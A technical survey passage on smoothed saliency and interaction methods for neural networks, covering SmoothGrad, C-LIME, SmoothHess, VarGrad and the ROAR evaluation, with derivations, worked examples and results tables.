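Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018) derived this series in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*. They found that it consists of the raw saliency map plus higher-order derivatives, with no separate term for smoothing, and concluded that SmoothGrad "does not make gradient of score function smooth". Smilkov and colleagues, by contrast, had presented the method as smoothing the gradient with a Gaussian kernel.

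The series is correct for smooth functions, but the conclusion does not follow, because the higher-order terms together carry out the smoothing. This is easy to check for a ripple, f(x) = sin(kx), whose derivative is k·cos(kx). Each Laplacian multiplies the function by −k², so the series becomes

k·cos(kx) · (1 − σ²k²/2 + σ⁴k⁴/8 − …) = k·cos(kx) · exp(−σ²k²/2)

If σk = 3, the final factor is 0.011, so SmoothGrad removes almost 99% of the ripple's gradient. The first correction alone would give a factor of −3.5, which reverses and enlarges the gradient, so we can infer little about the sum from its individual terms.

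The series also fails for ReLU networks. At x = −0.5, every derivative of max(0, x) is zero, so every term in the series is zero, yet SmoothGrad approaches 0.309 when σ = 1. Seo and colleagues assume a smooth score, though they acknowledge in a footnote that most modern networks are only piecewise differentiable. They justify the assumption by citing work on how well networks approximate smooth functions. But the series still fails if a close smooth approximation replaces the ReLU, because the derivatives at −0.5 are still close to zero and nearly all of the 0.309 is in the remainder that the series omits. Seo and colleagues did not test this experimentally, since computing the series for a real network is intractable.

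Part of the disagreement may come from two meanings of "smooth". By the smoothing identity, SmoothGrad's limit varies smoothly as the input changes. For the ReLU unit, the gradient's jump from 0 to 1 becomes the gradual curve Φ(x/σ). This also makes the map harder to alter with small changes to the input. But SmoothGrad does not blur the map across neighbouring pixels. If a linear model's weights alternate between 1 and −1 in a checkerboard pattern, its saliency map is a checkerboard, and SmoothGrad returns the same checkerboard at every noise level. Wang and colleagues compare the operation to the Gaussian blur used to denoise images, but SmoothGrad blurs the model's output as a function of pixel values, not the photograph or the map.

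### The best linear fit to the noisy copies

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is a widely used explanation method that needs no gradients. It perturbs an input many times, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple model to them. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, proved that a variant called C-LIME has the same limit as SmoothGrad. The variant differs from ordinary LIME in several ways:

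- The features are continuous, and the method does not sort their values into bins.
- The perturbations are Gaussian, centred on x, with the same covariance as SmoothGrad's noise.
- Every perturbed copy counts equally, whatever its distance from x.
- The simple model is linear, with no penalty on its weights and no selection of features.

The proof is a short calculation. C-LIME chooses a constant b and weights w to minimise

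E[(f(x + δ) − b − w·δ)²]

Setting the derivatives with respect to b and w to zero gives b = f_σ(x) and σ²w = E[δ f(x + δ)], so w is the vector in Stein's lemma. The weight of feature i is therefore the covariance between that feature and the score, divided by σ².

The raw gradient is the slope of the tangent at x, the best linear approximation very close to x. SmoothGrad's limit is the slope of the linear approximation with the lowest mean squared error over the region that the noise covers. For the ReLU unit at x = −0.5 with σ = 1, the tangent is flat at height 0, while the fitted line has a height of 0.198 at that point and a slope of 0.309.

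Some of the conditions can be relaxed. Agarwal and colleagues show that adding a squared penalty of strength λ changes the weights to (Σ + λI)⁻¹ times the covariance. If the noise has the same level σ in every feature, this multiplies the weight vector by σ²/(σ² + λ) and leaves its direction unchanged. But their differentiability condition is too weak. It requires f to be differentiable almost everywhere, with derivatives of finite average size. The step function satisfies this, yet at the jump with σ = 1, C-LIME's weight approaches 0.4 while SmoothGrad stays at 0. The equivalence also needs a continuity condition, which Lipschitz functions satisfy.

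Sharing a limit does not mean that the two methods reach it equally fast. Suppose the gradient of f is never longer than G. For SmoothGrad, Agarwal and colleagues give a sufficient number of samples,

n ≥ C (G/ε)² ln(d/p)

to bring the L2 error below ε with probability at least 1 − p, where C is an unspecified constant. The number of features d enters only through a logarithm. For C-LIME, with scores between −1 and 1, their bound is

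n ≥ C d ln(d/p) / m²

where m is the smallest of εσ², εσ³/‖x‖₂, ‖x‖₂ and 1/σ². This grows slightly faster than the number of features. Its dependence on ‖x‖₂ comes from the proof, which analyses a regression without a constant term. With a constant term, moving the origin does not change the fitted slopes.

A simpler calculation shows that SmoothGrad's root-mean-square error is at most G/√n in any number of dimensions, so 100 samples bring it to G/10 or less. But if the individual gradients mostly cancel and their average has length G/10, the error could be as large as the average itself, and an attacker who used that estimate could be moving in a direction determined mostly by noise.

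Agarwal and colleagues tested the equivalence on small neural networks with ten units per hidden layer. The data were a simulated set with 2 features, records of 10,503 Polish companies with 15 features, and records of 12,330 online shopping sessions with 11 features. With σ = 1, SmoothGrad and C-LIME nearly agreed after about 100 perturbations, far fewer than the bounds suggest. Smaller values of σ required fewer perturbations, although the C-LIME bound grows as σ approaches zero. These results do not carry over to images, because a linear fit with 150,528 weights and a constant needs at least 150,529 samples to have a unique solution.

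### Which fluctuations the noise removes

The ripple calculation extends to more complicated functions through Fourier analysis, which expresses a function as a sum of waves. Differentiation multiplies each wave's height by its frequency k, and averaging over Gaussian noise multiplies it by exp(−σ²k²/2). SmoothGrad does both, so it multiplies each wave by

k · exp(−σ²k²/2)

Mehrpanah and colleagues describe the gradient as a high-pass filter, the noise as a low-pass filter, and the combination as a band-pass filter. The multiplier is largest at k = 1/σ, which corresponds to a wavelength of 2πσ. For σ = 0.2 and pixel values from 0 to 1, the multipliers are:

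| Wavelength in pixel value | Raw gradient | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 62.8 | less than 10⁻³⁰ |
| 0.5 | 12.6 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 2.9 |
| 1.26 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

At this common noise level, SmoothGrad responds most strongly to waves longer than the full range of pixel values, and it averages out almost all of the fine fluctuations that a small adversarial perturbation could exploit.

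Changing the noise level moves the band, and this can reverse the ranking of two features. For f = 0.1·sin(20x₁) + sin(x₂), the raw gradient at the origin is (2, 1), so the first feature looks twice as important as the second. With σ = 0.2, SmoothGrad approaches (0.0007, 0.98), and the first feature seems almost irrelevant. Both vectors are correct, but SmoothGrad describes the effect of larger input changes than the raw gradient does.

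Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that any noise distribution with a density eventually suppresses high frequencies. Some of these distributions also reverse the gradients of certain waves. Uniform noise between −r and r, for example, multiplies a wave by sin(kr)/(kr), which is negative for some values of k. The Gaussian factor is always positive, so it shrinks waves without reversing them. Wang and colleagues also tested uniform noise as an alternative to SmoothGrad's Gaussian noise.

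"Frequency" here describes how the score changes as pixel values change, not how brightness changes across the photograph. Mehrpanah and colleagues stress this distinction, though they also found that fine spatial detail is more likely to have a high frequency in their sense. Their formula assumes that the function has a Fourier transform. A ReLU logit that grows without limit does not have one in the ordinary sense, so the formula covers fewer functions than the smoothing identity does.

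### The partial match with SoftPlus networks

Smoothing a network's units is a cheaper way to smooth the network. The SoftPlus function,

SoftPlus(z) = (1/β) log(1 + exp(βz))

is a rounded version of the ReLU, with a smaller β giving a rounder bend. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, replaced every ReLU in a trained network with SoftPlus and computed an ordinary gradient. This takes one forward and one backward pass, where they put SmoothGrad's usual cost at 10 to 50.

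They proved that the two methods are related for a single unit without a constant term, max(0, w·x). The slope of SoftPlus is 1/(1 + exp(−βz)), which is the cumulative distribution function of the logistic distribution. It plays the same role as Φ does for Gaussian noise. The SoftPlus gradient is therefore exactly the average ReLU gradient under logistic noise, which resembles Gaussian noise but has heavier tails. They match the two by setting σ = √(2π)·log(2)/β. They call this quantity a variance, but it is a standard deviation. For σ = 1, β is about 1.74, and the slopes compare as follows:

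| z | Gaussian noise, Φ(z) | SoftPlus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| −0.5 | 0.309 | 0.296 |
| −1 | 0.159 | 0.150 |
| −2 | 0.023 | 0.030 |
| −3 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

The match is close near the bend, but far below it SoftPlus gives about four times the slope.

In a full network, a single β causes a further mismatch. Noise of level σ in every feature gives w·x a standard deviation of σ‖w‖, so units with longer weight vectors receive more noise. To imitate this, each unit would need a β inversely proportional to the length of its weight vector. For a network with one hidden layer, exact smoothing is possible with a different activation function. If the output is the sum of v_j·max(0, w_j·x + b_j) over the hidden units, then SmoothGrad approaches

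Σⱼ v_j w_j Φ((w_j·x + b_j) / (σ‖w_j‖))

because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

With more layers, even this fails, because the inputs to later units are no longer Gaussian. For the two consecutive units in the SmoothDiff example, SmoothGrad with σ = 1 approaches 0.309 at u = 0, while replacing both units with SoftPlus at β = 1.74 gives 0.228. Lowering β to 0.43 gives the same value as SmoothGrad at u = 0, but at u = 2 it gives 0.51, where SmoothGrad approaches 0.93.

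Dombrowski and colleagues emphasise that their theorem does not cover deeper networks, for which they report only that the two kinds of map look similar and are much less noisy than the raw gradient. A SoftPlus map may therefore be a reasonable substitute when the aim is a cleaner picture, but it is riskier when the exact direction of the vector matters, as in an attack.

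## SmoothHess: averaged curvature

SmoothHess extends SmoothGrad to interactions by taking the Hessian of the smoothed function f_σ. For a ReLU network's logit, this differs from averaging Hessians over noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does with gradients. The Hessian is zero at almost every copy, so the average is zero at every noise level, even though f_σ has curvature.

### Why averaging Hessians fails

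For a single ReLU unit, max(0, x), the smoothed function has the slope Φ(x/σ). Differentiating again gives its curvature:

f_σ''(x) = φ(x/σ)/σ

where φ is the standard normal density. At x = −0.5 with σ = 1, the curvature is 0.352, while the average of the unit's own second derivative is 0.

The difference comes from the kink at zero. Suppose we estimate the curvature at each noisy copy by taking the change in slope between that copy and a point 0.01 to its right, then dividing by 0.01. For about 99.65% of copies, the slope does not change, so the estimate is 0. The other 0.35% lie less than 0.01 to the left of the kink, where the slope jumps from 0 to 1, so the estimate is 100. The average is therefore about 0.35. With a smaller step, fewer copies are close enough for the step to cross the kink, but each contributes a larger value, so the average stays close to 0.352. Averaging the exact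 second derivative leaves out this contribution because a noisy copy has zero probability of landing exactly on the kink.

The same thing happens with other noise distributions. *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning* (2026) shows that if the noise has density p, the smoothed ReLU has curvature p(−x). A copy that landed on the kink wouldn't help either. *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures* (2026) notes that automatic differentiation sets the second derivative there to zero by convention.

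SmoothHess can also recover the interaction between x₁ and x₂ in max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), which the ordinary Hessian misses. The noise in the sum x₁ + x₂ has standard deviation σ√2, so all four entries of the smoothed Hessian equal φ(s/(σ√2))/(σ√2), where s = x₁ + x₂ − 1. At the input (0.4, 0.4), s is −0.2.

| Noise level σ | Curvature of max(0, x) at −0.5 | Interaction in max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (0.4, 0.4) |
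|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00001 | 1.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.09 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

A SmoothHess value means little without its noise level, σ. For a single ReLU unit, the curvature is greatest when σ equals the input's distance to the kink. If σ is much smaller, hardly any noisy copies of the input reach the kink, and if it is much larger, the bend is spread over a wide region and the curvature at any one point is small.

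### The definition and the second-order Stein identity

Torop and colleagues define SmoothHess for Gaussian noise with any covariance matrix Σ, as the Hessian of the function

f_Σ(x) = E[f(x + δ)], with δ ~ N(0, Σ)

When Σ = σ²I, this is the smoothed function f_σ. SmoothGrad is the gradient of the same function, so SmoothGrad and SmoothHess together give the first- and second-order terms of its Taylor expansion. The expansion can also serve as a local model of f. For example, moving the input of a ReLU unit from −0.5 to 0.5 raises its output by 0.5. The raw gradient predicts no change. SmoothGrad with σ = 1 predicts 0.309, and adding half the smoothed curvature raises the prediction to 0.485.

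To compute SmoothHess from gradients, Torop and colleagues proved that for any Lipschitz function f,

∇²f_Σ(x) = E[Σ⁻¹δ ∇f(x + δ)ᵀ]

Multiplying the column vector Σ⁻¹δ by the row vector ∇f(x + δ)ᵀ gives a matrix called the outer product. Its entry for features i and j is entry i of Σ⁻¹δ times the derivative of f with respect to feature j at x + δ.

A short derivation starts from the smoothing identity, which for Σ = σ²I can be written as

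∇f_σ(x) = ∫ ∇f(z) q(z − x) dz

where q is the density of the noise. As in the derivation of Stein's lemma, only q needs differentiating, so it does not matter that ∇f may jump. This gives E[δ ∇f(x + δ)ᵀ]/σ². For the ReLU unit, this is the average of δ over the copies that activate it, counting the others as zero, divided by σ². The result is φ(x/σ)/σ, as before.

An earlier identity by Lin, Khan and Schmidt (2019) equated the same expression with the average Hessian, E[∇²f(x + δ)]. It requires f to have a continuous gradient, which ReLU networks lack. Torop and colleagues showed that even without this condition, the expression equals the Hessian of the smoothed function. Their result applies to logits, hidden units and softmax probabilities.

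The SmoothHess entry for features i and j is the covariance between the noise in feature i and the derivative with respect to feature j, divided by σ². This is the slope of the best-fit line that predicts the derivative from feature i. Similarly, the SmoothGrad entry for feature i is the slope of the best-fit line that predicts the score from feature i.

Function values alone are also enough to compute SmoothHess, through the formula

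∇²f_σ(x) = E[f(x + δ)(δδᵀ − σ²I)]/σ⁴

*A Formal Kinetic Theory for Zeroth-Order Newton Dynamics* (2026) uses this version for optimisation without gradients. The paper also shows that if the identity matrix is not subtracted, every diagonal entry of the estimate includes curvature that belongs to other features. On a quadratic function with Hessian H, an estimator that multiplies second differences by δδᵀ alone gives, after scaling, 2H + tr(H)I, where tr(H) is the sum of H's diagonal entries.

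### The estimator

The gradient version leads to a sampling method that begins like SmoothGrad, with n noise vectors δₖ drawn from N(0, Σ) and the gradient of f at each noisy copy. The remaining steps are:

1. For each copy, form the outer product of Σ⁻¹δₖ and the gradient at x + δₖ.
2. Average the n matrices to get a matrix M.
3. Return (M + Mᵀ)/2.

A Hessian is symmetric, but M usually is not when it is computed from finitely many samples, so the last step averages M with its transpose. The formula in Torop and colleagues' main text includes the division by 2, but the pseudocode in their appendix leaves it out, and following the pseudocode would double every entry.

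In the crease example at (0.4, 0.4) with σ = 0.2, suppose one noise vector is (0.3, 0.1). The noisy copy has a sum of 1.2, so its gradient is (1, 1). The outer product has rows (7.5, 7.5) and (2.5, 2.5), and making it symmetric gives rows (7.5, 5) and (5, 2.5). A copy that does not cross the crease contributes a matrix of zeros. Individual samples are far from the limit, a matrix with 1.10 in every entry, so a useful estimate needs many samples.

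SmoothGrad is the average of the same gradients, so it takes almost no extra computation. SmoothHess additionally requires n outer products, each with d² entries for d features.

The sampling error can be large when σ is small. A linear function whose derivatives all equal 1 has zero curvature, but with σ = 0.01 and 10,000 samples, the estimate of a typical off-diagonal entry is off by about 0.7. Using each noise vector twice, as δ and as −δ, removes this error because the two outer products cancel when the gradient is constant. Torop and colleagues found that these mirrored pairs can also speed up convergence on real networks. *Variance Stable Gaussian Smoothing Estimator for Arbitrary High-order Derivatives* (2026) discusses the same problem for estimates from function values, whose variance can grow without limit as the smoothing shrinks. Mirrored sampling stabilises estimates of second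 derivatives but generally not of higher ones.

### Sample and memory requirements

Torop and colleagues prove a bound on the number of samples for functions that are linear on each of finitely many regions. They measure the error by the spectral norm, the most that the error matrix can stretch a vector of length 1. For this error to be at most η with probability at least 1 − γ, it is enough that

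n ≥ (4/η²) (C√d + √(log(4/γ)/c))²

The proof gives two pairs of constants C and c, and the bound uses the pair that requires more samples. The bound squares √d, so it grows linearly with the number of features.

However, the constants depend on the function and the noise, so the number of samples needed grows linearly in d only while those constants stay fixed. For a linear function without mirrored sampling, a direct calculation shows that about d‖∇f‖²/(4σ²η²) samples are needed. If σ shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, as in the rule below, this number becomes quadratic in d.

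Memory is a more obvious limit, because the matrix has d² entries. At four bytes per entry, it takes about 2.5 megabytes for an MNIST image with 784 pixels and 38 megabytes for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels would need about 91 gigabytes. Torop and colleagues acknowledge that the method becomes resource-intensive for such images and note that other methods of measuring pairwise interactions share the problem.

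### How the covariance sets the neighbourhood

The covariance matrix controls which points around x count most. Its eigenvectors are directions in input space, and its eigenvalues are the variances of the noise along them. A user who cares about one part of an image could apply most of the noise to the pixels in that part and almost none to the rest. Torop and colleagues describe this option, but in their experiments they use independent noise with the same variance in every feature.

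With equal noise in many dimensions, nearly all noisy copies lie at about the same distance from x. The typical length of the noise is σ√d, and its spread around that length is only about 0.7σ, whatever the dimension. To explain a network's behavior at distance ε, one can therefore choose

σ = ε/√d

For MNIST and ε = 1, this gives σ = 0.036. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, SmoothGrad's common setting of 20% noise would put the noisy copies about 5.6 from the original, so the two methods can describe very different neighbourhoods of the same image. One formula in the SmoothHess paper sets the variance to r/√d for a radius r, but r/√d should be the standard deviation, as it is in the experiments.

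### The SoftPlus Hessian

The usual alternative is to replace every ReLU with SoftPlus and compute the exact Hessian of the new network. This requires no random samples, and for a single unit the result is close to that of SmoothHess. At x = −0.5, SoftPlus with β = 1.74 has a curvature of 0.362, and Gaussian smoothing with σ = 1 gives 0.352.

In deeper networks the two curvatures no longer match, and neither do the gradients. For the two consecutive units discussed under SmoothDiff, smoothing the output with σ = 1 gives a curvature of 0.352 at u = 0, while SoftPlus with β = 1.74 gives 0.306. More importantly, β does not correspond to any fixed distance in input space, so a user cannot tell in advance which β describes the network within a given radius.

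### Tests with known interactions

Torop and colleagues tested the methods on a problem where the right answer is known. They trained a six-layer ReLU network on a synthetic dataset called Four Quadrant, in which each input has two features between −2 and 2 and the label is K·x₁x₂. K is 5, 3, 12 or −10, depending on the quadrant. The interaction between the features is K within each quadrant, so at the origin a method that weights all directions equally should give the average of the four values, 2.5.

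SmoothHess gave about 2.5 at every noise level tested above σ ≈ 0.06. Below that, it picked up small irregularities in the trained network. The SoftPlus Hessian was tested with β from 0.1 to 10,000 and came close to 2.5 only for some values between about 100 and 3,000.

This confirms that SmoothHess averages symmetrically, but the test favours a method built to do so. For a function exactly equal to K·x₁x₂ in each quadrant, the definition of SmoothHess gives 2.5 at every noise level. As with SmoothGrad, opposite effects cancel in the average, which matches K in none of the four quadrants and has the wrong sign where K is −10.

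A second dataset, Nested Interactions, was used to test whether the noise level sets the distance over which SmoothHess measures curvature. The interaction between the two features was 1 within a radius of 1.2 around the origin and −5 outside it. The first feature also had a curvature of 1 within a radius of 0.6 and 0 beyond. At small σ, SmoothHess gave values near 1 for both. As σ increased, the curvature began to fall towards 0 at about σ = 0.18 and the interaction began to fall towards −5 at about σ = 0.32, the same order as the two radii. The SoftPlus Hessian showed no such pattern. The labels jump at the two circles, so a continuous network cannot fit them exactly, and the true curvature of the trained network is not known.

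### Prediction error around real images

The true interactions in an image classifier are unknown, so Torop and colleagues tested how well each method predicts the network's output near an image x. The prediction is a second-order Taylor approximation that uses the true output f(x) and the method's gradient and Hessian H, with H set to zero for methods that give only a gradient. The perturbation error is the squared difference between this prediction and the actual output, averaged over random points within an L2 distance ε of the image.

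They ran the test in 2023 on 200 test images each from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 100 from CIFAR-10. For each dataset they explained both the predicted class's logit and one unit in the next-to-last layer, at radii of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. SmoothGrad and SmoothHess together had the lowest error in all 18 settings. For the logit at radius 1, the errors were:

| Approximation | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
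|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad + SmoothHess | 0.000067 | 0.000043 | 0.12 |
| SoftPlus gradient + Hessian | 0.000081 | 0.000065 | 0.25 |
| SmoothGrad alone | 0.00039 | 0.00026 | 0.49 |
| SoftPlus gradient alone | 0.00039 | 0.00026 | 0.52 |
| Raw gradient | 0.067 | 0.060 | 5.0 |

Adding SmoothHess to SmoothGrad reduced the error by a factor of four to six. The advantage over the SoftPlus Hessian was smaller, from 1.2-fold on MNIST to about twofold on CIFAR-10. The researchers tuned SoftPlus more thoroughly, trying over 100 values of β but only three values of σ for SmoothHess. The rule σ = ε/√d worked well as a guide, since the best of the three values was 0.75ε/√d in every setting.

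SmoothHess also gave the lowest errors on a larger network, ResNet101, at all three radii. At radius 1 its error was 0.0069, against 0.017 for the SoftPlus Hessian and 0.033 for SmoothGrad alone. Swish, another smooth replacement for ReLU, did worse than SmoothHess throughout.

The errors varied widely between images. For CIFAR-10 logits at radius 1, the standard deviation was 0.43 for SmoothHess and 0.64 for the SoftPlus Hessian. Each is several times the corresponding mean, so a few difficult images may have strongly influenced the averages.

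The raw gradient's results are hard to interpret. On MNIST, its errors at all three radii imply that it differs from the network's average slope by a vector of length about 7, yet SmoothGrad's small errors show that the logit is almost linear over the same regions. It is unclear how both could be true of a five-layer network, so comparisons between the smoothed methods are more informative than comparisons with the raw gradient.

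A low perturbation error is also only indirect evidence that the individual interactions are right. Over random points in the ball, the mean square of δᵀHδ is proportional to tr(H)² + 2‖H‖²_F, where ‖H‖²_F is the sum of the squares of all the entries. If H has ten equal non-zero eigenvalues, the first term is five times as large as the second. A method could then achieve much of the reduction in error by estimating only the total curvature, tr(H), even if it assigned interactions to the wrong pairs of pixels. Torop and colleagues also used SmoothHess for attacks, which test the Hessian in particular directions rather than at random points.

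### Interactions in breathing tests

Torop and colleagues also applied SmoothHess to spirometry, in which a patient blows into a device that records the volume of exhaled air over time. Clinicians use the test to diagnose lung disease and normally discard a recording if the patient coughs. The researchers took 8,721 exhalations with detected coughing from the UK Biobank, a large health study. They trained a ReLU network to predict FEV₁, the volume a patient can exhale in one second, from 300 measurements of each exhalation.

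They examined two curves, grouping the measurements into half-second intervals. In the first curve, a cough in the first four seconds interrupted the exhalation and produced a plateau. SmoothGrad gave the first half second relatively little importance, but SmoothHess showed strong interactions between it and the plateau. In the second curve, which had no detectable cough in the first four seconds, the first half second was important by itself and its interactions were weaker.

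This pattern is medically plausible, since coughing is known to affect FEV₁, but two curves are too few to show that the network generally handles coughs this way. Comparing two network designs is a more useful check. Convolutional layers combine measurements within a fixed window, and a network with narrow windows mixes distant parts of the curve only in its last layers. As the designs would suggest, SmoothHess found mostly short-range interactions on the first curve in a network with narrow windows, and long-range ones in a network with wide windows.

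### Avoiding the full matrix

Many uses of SmoothHess do not require all d² entries. Averaging the product of one pixel's noise and the gradient gives one row of M, which is enough to find how that pixel interacts with every other. For interactions between regions, one can sum the noise and the derivatives separately within each region before multiplying. With 25 regions, the matrix has only 625 entries. Torop and colleagues presented CIFAR-10 results in this form, with 20 to 25 regions per image. In a picture of a car, for example, the region around the side mirror interacted positively with the front wheel.

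They also suggest estimating only the main eigenvectors of SmoothHess, the directions in which curvature is strongest. Methods for this need only the product of the matrix with a chosen vector v, and the Stein identity gives it directly:

∇²f_σ(x) v = E[δ (∇f(x + δ)·v)]/σ²

Each sample now contributes a vector instead of a matrix. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, this reduces the memory needed for the running average from about 91 gigabytes to 0.6 megabytes, although the sampling error remains.

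Recent work does this with Hessians without Gaussian smoothing. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) finds the main directions of curvature of the loss for inputs with 3,072 values. It uses Lanczos iteration, which builds the leading eigenvectors from repeated matrix-vector products. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) applies the same method to a model's internal activations, approximating each product by the difference between gradients at two nearby points. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) describes how a few well-chosen products can recover a Hessian with a known structure. For a ReLU logit, an exact Hessian-vector product is zero almost everywhere, so these approaches would need the smoothed version above or gradient differences over a large enough step.

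SmoothDiff might offer another shortcut. Hill and colleagues designed it to approximate the smoothed function's gradient quickly, and the difference between two such gradients at nearby inputs approximates the smoothed Hessian times the displacement between the inputs. But SmoothDiff ignores correlations between units, and any resulting error would carry over and could be larger relative to the small difference than to the gradient itself.

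### Other uses of input curvature

Explanation methods from 2025 and 2026 still mostly smooth the network's units. In *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis*, Najafi, Luo and Liu (2025) replace ReLU with SoftPlus and summarise each feature's influence, variability, curvature and interactions across a dataset. To save computation, they calculate only the diagonal of the Hessian by default, which leaves out interactions. They suggest that SmoothHess could replace this step, particularly when an analyst wants to control the neighbourhood, but they have not built it in.

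In *H-Sets*, Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026) look for groups of interacting pixels. They start from an important pixel in each region of an image, compute its row of the Hessian, and add the pixels whose entries exceed a threshold. They define the threshold on the signed entry, so it excludes strong negative interactions. Because they found that SoftPlus produced noisy interactions, they chose a different smooth approximation to ReLU. They use the Hessian only to find the groups and score them by another method, because second derivatives, like gradients, can suffer from saturation.

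Researchers also use Stein's identity to train neural networks that solve differential equations. This training requires second or higher derivatives of the network with respect to its inputs, and getting them by repeated backpropagation takes a lot of memory and computation. *Tensor-Compressed and Fully-Quantized Training of Neural PDE Solvers* (2025) instead estimates the derivatives from the network's outputs at noisy inputs. The smoothed network can represent the solution here, so its derivatives are the ones in the equation, whereas in an explanation the smoothed function is only a substitute for the network people use.

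## Squared and variance versions, and tests of faithfulness

SmoothGrad averages the gradients at the noisy copies and keeps their signs. Two common variants combine the same gradients differently. If gᵢ is the derivative with respect to feature i at a noisy copy, then for each feature:

- SmoothGrad gives the mean, E[gᵢ];
- SmoothGrad-Squared gives the mean square, E[gᵢ²];
- VarGrad gives the variance, E[gᵢ²] − E[gᵢ]².

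Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, describe VarGrad as the variance analogue of SmoothGrad. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, call SmoothGrad-Squared an unpublished variant, but note that it was the default in SmoothGrad's public code. A map labelled "SmoothGrad" may therefore have been made with SmoothGrad-Squared. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) lists more variants that multiply the gradients by the input.

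Rearranging the formula for the variance gives

SmoothGrad-Squared = (SmoothGrad)² + VarGrad

for each feature. Take again the two pixels whose derivatives are 3 or −1 and 2 or −2, each value at half of the noisy copies. SmoothGrad gives 1 and 0, VarGrad gives 4 and 4, and SmoothGrad-Squared gives 5 and 4.

### VarGrad as a measure of curvature

For a quadratic function with Hessian H, the gradient at a noisy copy is ∇f(x) + Hδ. Its i-th entry is

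gᵢ = ∂ᵢf(x) + Σⱼ Hᵢⱼδⱼ

The first term is the same for every copy, so it adds nothing to the variance. The noise values δⱼ are independent and each has variance σ², so

VarGradᵢ = σ² Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ²

VarGrad for feature i is σ² times the sum of the squared entries in row i of the Hessian. It measures how strongly the feature's derivative responds to changes in all the features, but doesn't show which features cause the response or whether they raise or lower the derivative.

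The gradient at x does not appear in this formula. Seo and colleagues used a Taylor series to extend the result to other smooth functions and concluded that VarGrad is independent of the gradient. In one sense this holds for any function, because adding a linear function w·x to f adds w to every gradient and leaves the variance unchanged. A purely linear model therefore gets a VarGrad of zero for every feature, however large its weights.

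The Taylor series for VarGrad fails for ReLU networks, as SmoothGrad's does, but VarGrad still detects their kinks. For max(0, x), the derivative at the noisy input is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise, so its variance is q(1 − q). At x = −0.5 with σ = 1, this variance is 0.213, although the Hessian at x is zero.

SmoothHess also gives a lower bound on VarGrad. Entry (i, j) of SmoothHess is the slope of the best-fit line that predicts the derivative for feature i from the noise in feature j. VarGrad for feature i is at least σ² times the sum of the squared entries in row i, because these lines together account for that much of the derivative's variance. In the ReLU example the lower bound is 0.124. VarGrad needs no d × d matrix, but it gives only one number per feature.

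SmoothGrad and VarGrad can rank features in opposite orders. For f = 0.1·sin(20x₁) + sin(x₂) at the origin with σ = 0.2, the values are:

| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 2 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.0007 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 2.0 | 0.96 |
| VarGrad | 2.0 | 0.0008 |

The first feature's derivative oscillates rapidly between 2 and −2. These values cancel in SmoothGrad's average, but their squares do not.

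### Why these maps give no attack direction

Replacing f by −f reverses every gradient, so an attacker who wants to raise the function's value must move the input the opposite way. But the absolute, squared and variance maps stay the same. They can help an attacker choose which pixels to change, but not whether to brighten or darken them.

These maps are not gradients of a smoothed function either. In the gradient of a smooth function, the rate at which the first entry changes with x₂ must equal the rate at which the second entry changes with x₁, because both are the same second derivative. For f = x₁²x₂ at (1, 0) with σ = 0.2, the two rates are:

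| Average over noisy copies | First entry with x₂ | Second entry with x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Signed gradients (SmoothGrad) | 2 | 2 |
| Absolute values | 0 | 2 |
| Squares | 0 | 4.48 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.32 |

Only SmoothGrad passes. The other three are not, in general, gradients of any function, so no surrogate model has them as its ordinary saliency map.

### Remove and retrain

One way to test a saliency map is to delete the pixels it ranks highest and see how much the network's accuracy falls. But an image with most of its pixels missing is unlike the training data, so accuracy may fall sharply whichever pixels are deleted. Hooker and colleagues took a ResNet-50 classifier with 76.7% accuracy on ImageNet and replaced a random 90% of each image's pixels with a constant colour. Accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on images altered the same way reached 63.5%.

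Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), therefore includes retraining:

1. Compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked pixels with the average value of each colour channel.
3. Train a network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat with five networks at each level of removal: 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.

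Removing features in the order given by a good ranking should make accuracy fall sharply. The procedure was first checked on artificial data in which only 4 of 16 features were informative, using a ranking that put the useless features first. Accuracy dropped quickly without retraining, which made the worst possible ranking look good. When the model was retrained, accuracy held until the informative features began to be removed.

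They then tested three image datasets, using 15 noisy copies for each smoothed map. They also ran the reverse test, keeping the highest-ranked pixels and replacing the rest. The table shows accuracy in percent when only a tenth of the pixels remain. With a good ranking, accuracy should be low in the "lowest 10%" columns and high in the "highest 10%" columns.

| Ranking | Birdsnap, lowest 10% kept | Birdsnap, highest 10% kept | Food 101, lowest 10% kept | Food 101, highest 10% kept |
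|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 38.1 | 37.2 | 68.4 | 68.1 |
| Raw gradient | 56.1 | 57.5 | 78.4 | 78.8 |
| SmoothGrad | 65.0 | 64.6 | 83.1 | 83.3 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.4 | 55.3 | 8.3 | 73.1 |
| VarGrad | 9.2 | 55.0 | 15.7 | 74.2 |

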